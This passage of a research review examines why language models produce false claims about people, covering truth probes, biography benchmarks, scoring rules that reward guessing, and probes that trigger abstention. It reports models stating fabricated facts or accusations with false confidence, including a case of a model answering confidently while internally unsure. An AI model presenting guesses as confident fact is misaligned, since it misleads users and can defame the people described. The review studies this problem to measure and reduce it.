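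Training directly on associated hallucinations raised the model's abstention rate on them to only 33%. The rate on unassociated hallucinations was 23.5%, so the training carried over only slightly. This was a single, fairly light round of fine-tuning, and heavier training might do better.

### How far the sorting rule builds in the result

The rule classes a false answer as an associated hallucination when the name strongly influences it. So, unsurprisingly, attention from the name looks much the same for these hallucinations as for correct answers, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge.

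The rule probably also sorts answers by confidence. If a model spreads its probability thinly over many possible fathers with or without access to the name, blocking the name will usually make little difference. Many uncertain answers would then fall into the unassociated group, which would help to explain why the answer's probability was a good detector there but useless for associated hallucinations.

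The researchers ran two checks that they present as independent of the rule, corrupting the model's activity at the name in one and at the answer position in the other. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated hallucinations, but affected unassociated hallucinations much less. The check at the name is only partly independent, because information stored there reaches the answer through the same attention that the rule measures.

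Measurements at the name itself are more convincing. In Llama's middle layers, the name vectors for unassociated hallucinations were about 5% shorter than those for correct answers, while those for associated hallucinations were about the same length. Page views are better evidence still, because they come from outside the model. They support the idea that associated hallucinations involve people who appear often in the model's training data, though they don't show that these hallucinations are undetectable.

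The rule makes the contrast between the two groups look larger than a more neutral sorting would. But it doesn't guarantee that a detector will fail on associated hallucinations. Matching true and false answers on how much they depend on the name removes one clue, but a detector could still have distinguished them using a separate signal of truth. The best detector found only a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.69. It also read the model's activity before the model had written its answer, so it would have missed any signal that appears later.

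### Support from surnames and Wikipedia

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar conclusion without blocking attention. They invented 20,000 people, gave each a birth city, university, employer and three other attributes, and trained small models on texts about half of them. A setting $\rho$ controlled how often a person's surname determined an attribute, from never at $\rho=0$ to nearly always at $\rho=0.9$.

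Some detectors, including probes and confidence measures, worked well at $\rho=0$ but became much worse as $\rho$ rose. Training the models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

The people in that test were unfamiliar to the models, and only their surnames had strong associations. A model can therefore make a confident false claim about an unfamiliar person. This makes the two kinds of hallucination harder to separate, because an answer about such a person can depend heavily on one part of the name.

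Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each question, they compared the set of Wikipedia articles that mention its entities, $A$, with the set that mention the entities in the model's usual answer, $B$:

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If 100 articles mention one entity, 60 mention the other and 40 mention both, $J$ is $40/120\approx0.33$. As the overlap rose, the models became more confident in their answers and repeated them more consistently, even when they were wrong. In the two smaller models, where the researchers could also test probes, most detectors were barely better than chance for the group with the highest overlap. Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the training data, so these results don't prove that an association caused any particular error.

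### The case that hidden states do represent truth

According to older research, a model's internal activity carries information about truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on this activity to separate true statements from false ones about cities, animals and other topics. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, later applied the method to ten newer models. The method had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements for Llama 3.1 8B, but did worse as typos, odd word order or translation made the statements less like ordinary text.

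Such a probe might only detect that two things often appear together, as Beijing and China do. Negation is a good test of this, because "Beijing is not in China" keeps the association but is false. Azaria and Mitchell's original probes failed on negated statements.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets that separate whether a statement is true from how strongly its words are associated. For statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", truth had a correlation of −0.89 with how probable LLaMA-2-70B found the text. They still found directions in the models' internal activity that separated true from false statements across several topics and sentence forms, especially in larger models. Changing a model's activity could also make it treat false statements as true.

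Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on plain statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. The probes in layers 4 to 10 got the negated statements almost entirely backwards, as they would if they were detecting association rather than truth. Probes in the middle layers started to classify the negated statements correctly.

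This is good evidence that a model can represent truth separately from association, at least for simple facts. But Marks and Tegmark deliberately used statements whose truth their models very likely understood. In many associated hallucinations, the model may not have stored the fact that contradicts the false claim. For example, a model could say that Obama was born in Chicago if it had stored only his link to that city and not his birth in Honolulu.

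Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied the models' own answers, which is closer to what Cheang and colleagues did. Orgad and Toker's probes read the tokens that contain the answer, so they could use activity that appears only after the model has selected an answer. The probes predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95, but worked poorly on tasks that required different skills from the ones they were trained on. They could sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model rarely gave.

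Their results for different kinds of error partly support Cheang and colleagues. A model's internal activity predicted whether the model would give many different answers to a question, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. It was much worse at predicting whether the model would consistently give the same wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67.

A high overall score can hide this weakness. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones, its score on Llama's natural mix of errors would be

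$$0.84\times0.93+0.16\times0.69\approx0.89$$

That looks like a good truth detector, although most of the score comes from recognising guesses.

### Replies from 2026

Two studies suggest that some apparent truth signals have simpler explanations. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, compared a "correctness direction" with the answers of 12 models. In all 36 comparisons on three general-knowledge tests, the direction was 3.4 to 26 percentage points less accurate than the models' own choices. It seemed mostly to reflect which answer the model had already picked. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to information from the output raised AUROC by 0.0016 to 0.06.

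Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Many misconceptions are strong but false associations, so this result is some of the best evidence against the view that internal activity reflects only recall.

It may not help much with false claims about people, though. A direction computed from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy. An answer can be judged false without its question if it is a complete statement, but a short answer such as "Chicago" is neither true nor false without the question.

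Asking a model to check its answer may reveal more about whether the answer is correct. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models answer questions and then asked them whether the answers were correct. Probing for correctness gave an AUROC of 0.741 before the second question and 0.812 after it. When the researchers asked instead whether the answer was *incorrect*, the original probe's AUROC dropped to 0.650, but removing directions related to the wording of the instruction raised it to 0.802. A judgement can therefore be present internally even when the model expresses it badly. The questions covered mathematics, science, exam subjects and trivia, so it is unclear how well this works for associated errors about people.

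The answer may also depend on how developers trained the model. After allowing for clues in the wording of the questions, Kazei found that hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about 3 points in Qwen3-1.7B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 21 to 25 points on two standard trivia datasets, and a probe trained on one dataset kept about 81% of the advantage on the other. Meta's later training for Llama 3 included examples of declining to answer questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Kazei doesn't show that this training created the signal, but if it did, a chat model might do better than the base version of Llama that Cheang and colleagues tested.

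Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile these findings in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. In 12 models, they blocked attention from the key words in a question and checked whether this changed how a probe classified the answer. The probe tended to depend on information from the question when the entity was popular, and more often on the answer alone when it was obscure. Detectors that took account of both patterns improved AUROC by up to 10%. But Cheang and colleagues also found strong information flow from famous names in associated hallucinations, so it doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

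Researchers also differ in what they count as an error, which adds to the confusion. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than confident errors. They also sorted confident errors by whether any rewording of the question produced the right answer. Internal signals were most useful for errors that no rewording fixed. Neither group exactly matches associated hallucinations. If a model outputs Chicago for one wording and Honolulu for another, it has the right fact available, but it may not if it outputs Chicago every time.

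The two sides could settle much of their disagreement with a test that keeps the entities the same and changes only the relation between them. A truth signal should distinguish "this detective investigated the murder" from "this detective committed the murder", even though both associate the detective with the murder. They would need to include people about whom the model knows little else, and report errors that match an association separately from those that don't.

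### Witnesses, reporters and people who share a name

If a model has stored a crime reporter's connection to a murder more firmly than the reporter's role, it could name the reporter as the murderer. The same could happen to a witness, a detective or a victim's lawyer. The model might repeat the same accusation each time, and a familiarity signal would not reveal the error.

This is an inference from the experiments, because Cheang and colleagues tested family relations and birth dates, Wang and colleagues tested invented profiles and trivia, and accusations could behave differently. A model may have stored the person's profession as firmly as the link to the crime, and the profession would contradict the false claim. Developers may also have trained the model to be careful about accusing people.

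A truth probe might not help with false claims about people even if it worked on simple facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) warns that such probes probably capture a mixture of truth and widely accepted belief. If many articles repeated a false rumour about someone, a probe could rate the rumour as true. A probe could also label an unresolved accusation as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes with only two categories often confidently gave one of those labels to statements that were neither.

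Models can make a similar error when two people share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) asked models to write biographies for 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 entities on average. The models could combine true facts about different people into a single biography that described no real person. Checking each sentence separately can miss this error, because every sentence may be true of somebody with that name.

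Models can still confuse people who share a name when they look up sources. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about different people with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often gave ambiguous answers or merged details about different people. These errors came from misreading documents in the prompt rather than from faulty recall, so they are most relevant to chatbots that search the web. Jeffery Battle's lawsuit against Microsoft alleges a mix-up of this kind.

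Both studies examine the text that models produce, so we can again only infer what happens to the familiarity signal. If a private citizen shares a name with a convicted murderer, the model could be recalling accurate facts about the wrong person. Adding the citizen's job or home town to the question might help, but only if the model uses those details to rule out the murderer. If it has stored nothing about the citizen, the murderer's biography may still be its strongest association.

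## Tests of the biographies that models write

Researchers can check the biographies a model writes without access to its weights, which they would need to probe its activations. They can therefore test commercial models that outsiders can't inspect, and count both the false claims and the abstentions.

### How a biography becomes a score

*FActScore* (2023) was an influential early test. Researchers gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, then split each reply into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim. "She was born in Leeds and studied law" contains two. Annotators labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. The score is the percentage of relevant claims that are supported, so a biography with 40 relevant claims, 30 of them supported, would score 75%.

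According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of FActScore, the original annotators covered 183 Wikipedia entities. The share of claims that had support was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. Search probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the researchers didn't test the same model with and without search.

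The score measures only the claims a model makes, so a model can raise it by writing less or by declining to write about obscure people. A test therefore needs to count abstentions separately. The score also gives every claim the same weight, so a biography with 49 correct details and one invented criminal conviction would score 98%.

Other researchers have changed what gets checked. LongFact++ labels individual named entities instead of whole claims. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* tests for biographies that mix up people with the same name by sorting the claims into groups that could each describe one person, then checking each group.

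OpenAI used a different test, PersonQA, which asks questions about people and "aims to elicit hallucinations" (quoted in Willison's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*). The 2025 results drew attention because newer models did worse. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* gives hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

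### Scores for recent commercial models

There seem to be no comparable public scores for the leading models of late 2026. OpenAI has moved to broader tests that don't separate questions about people from other questions. The hallucination test in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July, made slightly fewer errors on this test than GPT-5.5. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test.

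OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update for which the company added fact-heavy conversations and difficult medical, legal and financial questions to its tests. A grading model with web access checked the answers for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets of prompts. OpenAI warns that it chose difficult prompts, so the error rates don't reflect ordinary use.

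The company reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim. These can differ widely for biographies, which contain many claims. If a model gets 10% of claims wrong and each biography contains 20 independent claims, about 88% of its biographies would contain an error. Cutting the error rate per claim by 60%, to 4%, would still leave an error in about 56% of them.

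Anthropic tests its models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the company's April 2026 results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of one difficult set correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the correct answers minus the incorrect ones, was about the same. Letting a correct answer offset an incorrect one makes sense for trivia but not for accusations.

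These questions aren't specifically about people either. No recent study appears to compare the leading models on people with and without search. Search may help less with private citizens than with celebrities, because it may return nothing useful or results about someone else with the same name.

### Two models with the same accuracy

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of abstention. It tested 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on entities drawn at random from Wikidata. Each model answered ten sets of 150 questions. A typical question asked for a 200-word overview of Robin Williams that included his occupation, place of birth and children. Questions about people also gave years of birth and death to help the model identify the right person.

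To grade the replies, software first sorted them into three groups: abstentions, replies that matched the entity's reference description, and hallucinations. It then checked the matching replies for the three requested facts, each worth one point. An abstention earned one point out of three, and a hallucination earned none. The final score also included a small adjustment for question difficulty.

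| Model | Matched the description | Abstained | Hallucinated | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 31.2% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% | 19.5% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22% | 55.9% | 22% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78% | 0.4% | 22% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 46% | 49.7% | 4% | 49.6% |

The rounded figures for the last three models follow from their published abstention and hallucination rates.

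Llama and Gemma were equally accurate, each describing 38.8% of the entities correctly. On the other 61.2%, Llama abstained about half the time, while Gemma nearly always gave a description that didn't match the entity. For every 1,000 entities, Gemma would produce about 287 more hallucinated descriptions than Llama.

Llama's final score was higher than Gemma's only because the scoring gave credit for abstaining. Correct facts earned Llama about 18.4% of the available points and Gemma about 18.8%. Abstentions added 10.4 points to Llama's score and less than one to Gemma's. Without that credit, Gemma would have scored slightly higher than Llama despite hallucinating almost twice as often.

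A single score isn't sufficient, however, even when it gives credit for abstention. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-Mini finished less than two points apart, although GPT-4.1-mini hallucinated more than five times as often and supplied many more correct facts. Someone worried about false claims would prefer GPT-5-Mini, though a user looking up a film might prefer GPT-4.1-mini.

A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model abstains on the right questions. GPT-oss-20B abstained more often than GPT-5-Mini, but about half of the replies it did give were hallucinations, compared with 8% for GPT-5-Mini. Robertson and colleagues warn that too much abstention makes a model less useful, and suggest that models direct users to reliable information when they abstain.

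The grading makes some of these figures uncertain. The first stage measures how similar a reply is to a reference text, so it could reject a true description that emphasises different things. The second stage counts a missing fact as wrong, so its "hallucinations" include omissions. The first stage agreed with human judgement 79% of the time and the second 88%. About 40% of the larger commercial models' replies that reached the second stage had exactly one error, which in some cases may have been an omission.

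The benchmark also covers businesses, paintings and other entities, and it oversamples the less common types, so its rates can't be read as rates for people. A model might behave quite differently on biographies, as Gemma-4-12B's extra caution about people suggests.

### Why some facts invite guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical explanation for errors like these. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

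Kalai and colleagues first turn a language model into a classifier. Given a collection of statements, half true and half false ones chosen at random, the classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes its own statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some corrections. If the training data contain no information about someone's birthday, the classifier can only guess and will be wrong about half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 100%, so nearly every birthday the model writes for such a person will be wrong.

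To estimate how common such gaps are, they use facts that appear only once in the training data. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birthdays in a large collection appear just once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern the model could learn, the result is

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

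Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last term, $\delta$, measures the model's miscalibration, or how much its probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training data. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

Suppose 20% of 100 million birthday examples concern a birthday that appears only once. With 364 possible wrong dates, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a well-calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. These errors can be about birthdays the model never saw, which it would have to guess even if it had memorised every birthday it saw once.

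The bound applies to models straight after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), makes a similar argument but doesn't account for questions or "I don't know" replies. The newer argument includes both, which makes it more relevant to chatbots.

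### The arithmetic of guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage it. Of the ten popular ones they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p\times1+(1-p)\times0=p$$

Abstaining scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better. Even a random birthday has an expected score of 1/365.

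Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and telling the model the value of $t$ in the question. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only if $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above $t$. For $t=0.9$, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.8-0.2\times9=-1$, so the model should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is $0.95-0.05\times9=0.5$, so it should answer. (For $t=0.75$ the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

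OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The last three rows below show how different penalties would change their scores.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 ($t=0.5$) | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 ($t=0.75$) | −56 | −201 |

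On ordinary accuracy, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With either penalty it scores much lower than the other model, but both fall below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would beat them. The comparison is a little unfair because the prompts didn't mention a penalty, so neither model could adjust to it. But a strict penalty can favour a model that answers nothing on a hard test, so the share of right answers should appear alongside any penalised score.

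### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues point out that their bound does not make hallucination inevitable. A system that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The bound applies to pretraining and may no longer hold after later training.

The claim about benchmarks is less well supported than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues show that most of the tests they examined reward guessing, but they don't show that changing the tests would make models guess less. Developers can also train models to abstain while those tests remain popular. In OpenAI's own example, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on more than half the questions, even though abstaining didn't improve its accuracy.

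A threshold also works only if the model's confidence is reliable. Suppose a model is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. With $t=0.9$ it would answer, and its expected score would be $0.6-0.4\times9=-3$. Many associated hallucinations are similar, in that a strong link to the person produces a confident falsehood. The penalty would expose the problem on a test, and training against it might help, but telling the model about the threshold wouldn't be enough.

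The theory also explains invented birthdays better than invented crimes. Whether someone has a criminal conviction is a yes-or-no question with only one wrong answer, so $E=1$ and the formula's second term becomes 2. This makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. The question of what crime someone committed has many wrong answers, but for most people the right answer is "none". A model can learn this pattern, so the answer isn't an arbitrary fact in the theory's sense. A model's false accusations probably have some other cause, such as a strong association or a question that presupposes guilt.

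Kalai and colleagues also accept that their framework treats all errors alike. They write that a penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the use and the user. They define a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so a wrong birth year counts as much as a false murder charge. Adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

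### What the text can't reveal

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had an internal signal that the name was unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues made models from the same releases as Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B abstain more by steering along a latent for unfamiliar names. Gemma's 2.5% abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect such names, since its training may not have linked that signal strongly enough to abstention.

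Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 gave an answer confidently although it was unsure. Someone who saw only the answers could not have distinguished those cases from mistakes the model made when it was fully confident.

Most published output tests don't measure how often models make damaging claims about people, though such tests could. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a figure of 6% for "ethical violations" in some analyses, but that category combines defamation with a chatbot's wrong advice about an airline refund and with invented court rulings. The 6% is also a share of hallucinations, not of answers, so it doesn't measure how likely a question about a person is to produce an accusation.

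Labeling damaging claims in existing biography tests would help, but the samples are too small to measure rare events. If none of 183 biographies contained a false accusation, the true rate could be as high as 1.6% at 95% confidence. Counting accusations also wouldn't measure how persuasive they are. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes false reports of crimes with invented quotations from reputable sources. Scoring each claim separately would count an accusation and three fake quotations about the same as four wrong dates.

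A better method may already exist. For its July system card, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used another model to label the results. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment rules. It also looked for fabricated facts and described their overall rate as very low, but warned that these labels were less precise. The same procedure could count false accusations against named people if someone checked each accusation against reliable sources. Checking accusations against private citizens would be difficult, because there may be no public source showing that they did nothing wrong.

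## Trials of internal signals as a trigger for abstention

Tests of a model's answers can't show whether an internal warning could have prevented a particular falsehood. Several groups have tried to act on such warnings. A developer can use them before the model answers, to make it abstain or look the person up, during the answer, to flag an invented detail or end the answer at that point, or in training, to reward the model for correcting itself.

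### Checking the name before the answer

A familiarity probe can score a question with little compute before the model answers. In Brzezinka's comparison, among models that never abstained, the probe predicted wrong answers about as well as semantic entropy did. If the score is low, the system can decline to answer, ask which person the user means, or run a search.

But the probe produces a single result for the whole question. It might allow a question about Andrej Karpathy's papers because his name is familiar, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku credited him with someone else's work. It could also block a question about a minor footballer's club, even if the club is the only fact the model has stored about him.

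False alarms are a bigger problem than they first appear. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose users ask 1,000 questions about people, and 100 of them concern someone the model does not know. A detector catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the other 900:

$$100\times0.85+900\times0.20=85+180=265$$

Only 85 of the 265 flags are right, or 32%. If the model abstained every time, 180 questions about people it knows would go unanswered, while 15 about strangers would still get through. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

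| False-alarm rate | Strangers caught | Known people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85 | 180 | 32% |
| 10% | 85 | 90 | 49% |
| 1% | 85 | 9 | 90% |

The share of flags that are correct also depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions were about strangers, 81% of the flags from the detector with 20% false alarms would be correct (425 of 525). The same detector could work well in a service for looking up acquaintances and badly in one that mostly gets questions about celebrities.

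A 1% false-alarm rate is achievable on some tasks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude write a short safety assessment of each conversation after it replies. At that rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful. This method detects misuse rather than factual errors, and it uses the model's written judgement rather than its activations. The result is a useful benchmark for a system that handles every conversation, but it doesn't show that a familiarity probe could do as well.

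### Flagging invented details as the model writes

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinations in long answers. Three of them had earlier helped find the known- and unknown-entity latents. The probes score every token as the model produces it, so a system can flag one date in a biography without rejecting the rest.

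To train the probes, the researchers needed long answers with a label on each detail. They started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and added LongFact++, which is about ten times larger. LongFact++ contains questions on specialised topics, requests for academic references, questions about well-known court cases and 500 prompts for biographies. Every prompt also asked for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible.

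Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the details in each answer and searched the web for them. It labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the researchers counted the last two categories as hallucinated. A detail also had to be correct in context, so a real university would count as hallucinated if the person in the biography never studied there.

The simplest probe calculates the probability that token $i$ belongs to a hallucinated detail:

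$$p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's activity at that token in a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training, and $\sigma$ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. A detail's score is the highest score among its tokens, so a detail whose tokens score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.8.

The highest score is more useful than the average because an error may affect only part of a detail. In "born in 2002", the last two digits might be the only mistake. The training objective allows for this by combining two penalties:

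$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\!\left(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\right)$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label $y$. The first sum is over individual tokens, where the weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a detail and 1 for all others. The second sum is over whole details. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the most revealing one.

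A stronger version of the probe also trains low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B on LongFact:

| Detector | AUROC | Hallucinated details caught at a 10% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

The researchers measured semantic entropy by sampling ten continuations from the point just before each detail. This method did worse than the probes, even though it took more computation. Asking the model directly whether a sentence contained a hallucination also worked poorly on long answers, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.68.

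The probes did better on short trivia questions, where the version with adapters had an AUROC of 0.98. But that test kept only questions the model got right all five times or wrong all five times, which removed the borderline cases. Training only on short answers also left a probe about 0.10 behind on long ones. A good score on trivia is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will handle biographies.

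Adapters change the model that writes the answers, which can make those answers worse. A linear probe avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, unrestricted adapters cut accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%, and a grading model rated the adapted model's replies better than the original's only 36% of the time. When Obeso and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's output, both measures recovered and the AUROC barely fell.

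A more complicated probe may not reduce false alarms much. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. They report that AUROC on LongFact rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. Their results table gives identical figures for AUROC and accuracy, which are different measures, so the AUROC gain may be a reporting error.

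A probe trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text that another model had written, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. The probe had no access to the second model's uncertainty, so it must have relied on the text and on information about the subject encoded in the model it was trained on. This is useful for checking a commercial model from outside, but it also means that a high score is not direct evidence of a warning signal inside the model that wrote the claim.

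### How reliable are the labels?

A probe trained on web-checked labels can learn the checker's mistakes. To measure these mistakes, Obeso and colleagues had a model reword passages from Wikipedia and plant 904 factual errors in them. Their labelling system found 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. A human who checked 50 details from real answers agreed with the system on 84%.

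Those rates could produce many wrong labels. If 200 of 1,000 details were false, the system would correctly flag about 161 of them, but it would also flag about 126 of the 800 sound details. About 44% of its "hallucinated" labels would then be wrong. This is only an illustration, since the true share of false details varies between models and topics, but it shows why Obeso and colleagues regard label errors as a limit on both training and testing.

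The labelling model can hallucinate. In one case it flagged a false claim about the size of an investment in Facebook, although the answer it was checking never mentioned the investment. The researchers discarded any label whose quoted text did not appear word for word in the answer. This removes invented quotations, but the model can still misjudge text that does appear in the answer.

More accurate labels might slightly improve the probes' measured performance. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the measured AUROC rose by about 0.01. But both labelling models came from the same company and relied on web search, so both could tend to reject true claims that are hard to find online.

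### What abstaining costs

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether the probe could stop a false answer in progress. Models answered questions from SimpleQA, and if any token scored above a threshold, the system cut off the answer and replaced it with an admission of ignorance. These figures, worked out from the published rates at a threshold of 0.5, show what would happen to 1,000 questions:

| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
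|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

The share of questions that Llama 3.3 70B attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The system removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. Someone who fears a false accusation might welcome that trade, but a user who wants information probably wouldn't, especially as about half the remaining answers are still wrong.

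Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Llama's score rises from −337 to +1. With a penalty of three points, it rises from −1,435 to −189, which is still below the zero a model would get by declining every question. SimpleQA is hard for these models, and a stronger model would have more right answers to lose by abstaining.

Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not reliable enough for production. Long answers make the problem worse because each added detail is another chance for a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 10% per detail and errors are independent, a biography with 30 true details has a 96% chance of at least one false alarm. Stopping at the first flag would cut short nearly every accurate biography of that length. Marking doubtful details without stopping the answer is more realistic, although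 readers may learn to ignore the marks.

The probe also has trouble with false relationships between real things. For example, a biography may falsely state that a real scientist joined a real academy in a particular year. The labelling system sometimes handled this by marking a whole phrase, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed for such errors. Falsely naming a reporter as the murderer in a case they covered would be an error of this kind.

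### Biographies of famous people

All 500 biography prompts concern notable people, and the researchers removed any reply in which a model refused to write the biography. The results therefore cover only biographies that models wrote about people with a public record. The researchers report similar scores for different types of detail, such as names and dates, but don't break the results down by how famous the person is.

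The probe could perform better or worse on private citizens. A model with nothing stored about someone has to guess, and guesses are easier to detect than false associations. But the probe may mistake a true detail about a private citizen for an invented one, and so may a labelling system that can't find the detail online. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to check biographies of themselves. They would need to include people who share a name with someone better known, and count both the true details that the probe flags and the false ones that it misses.

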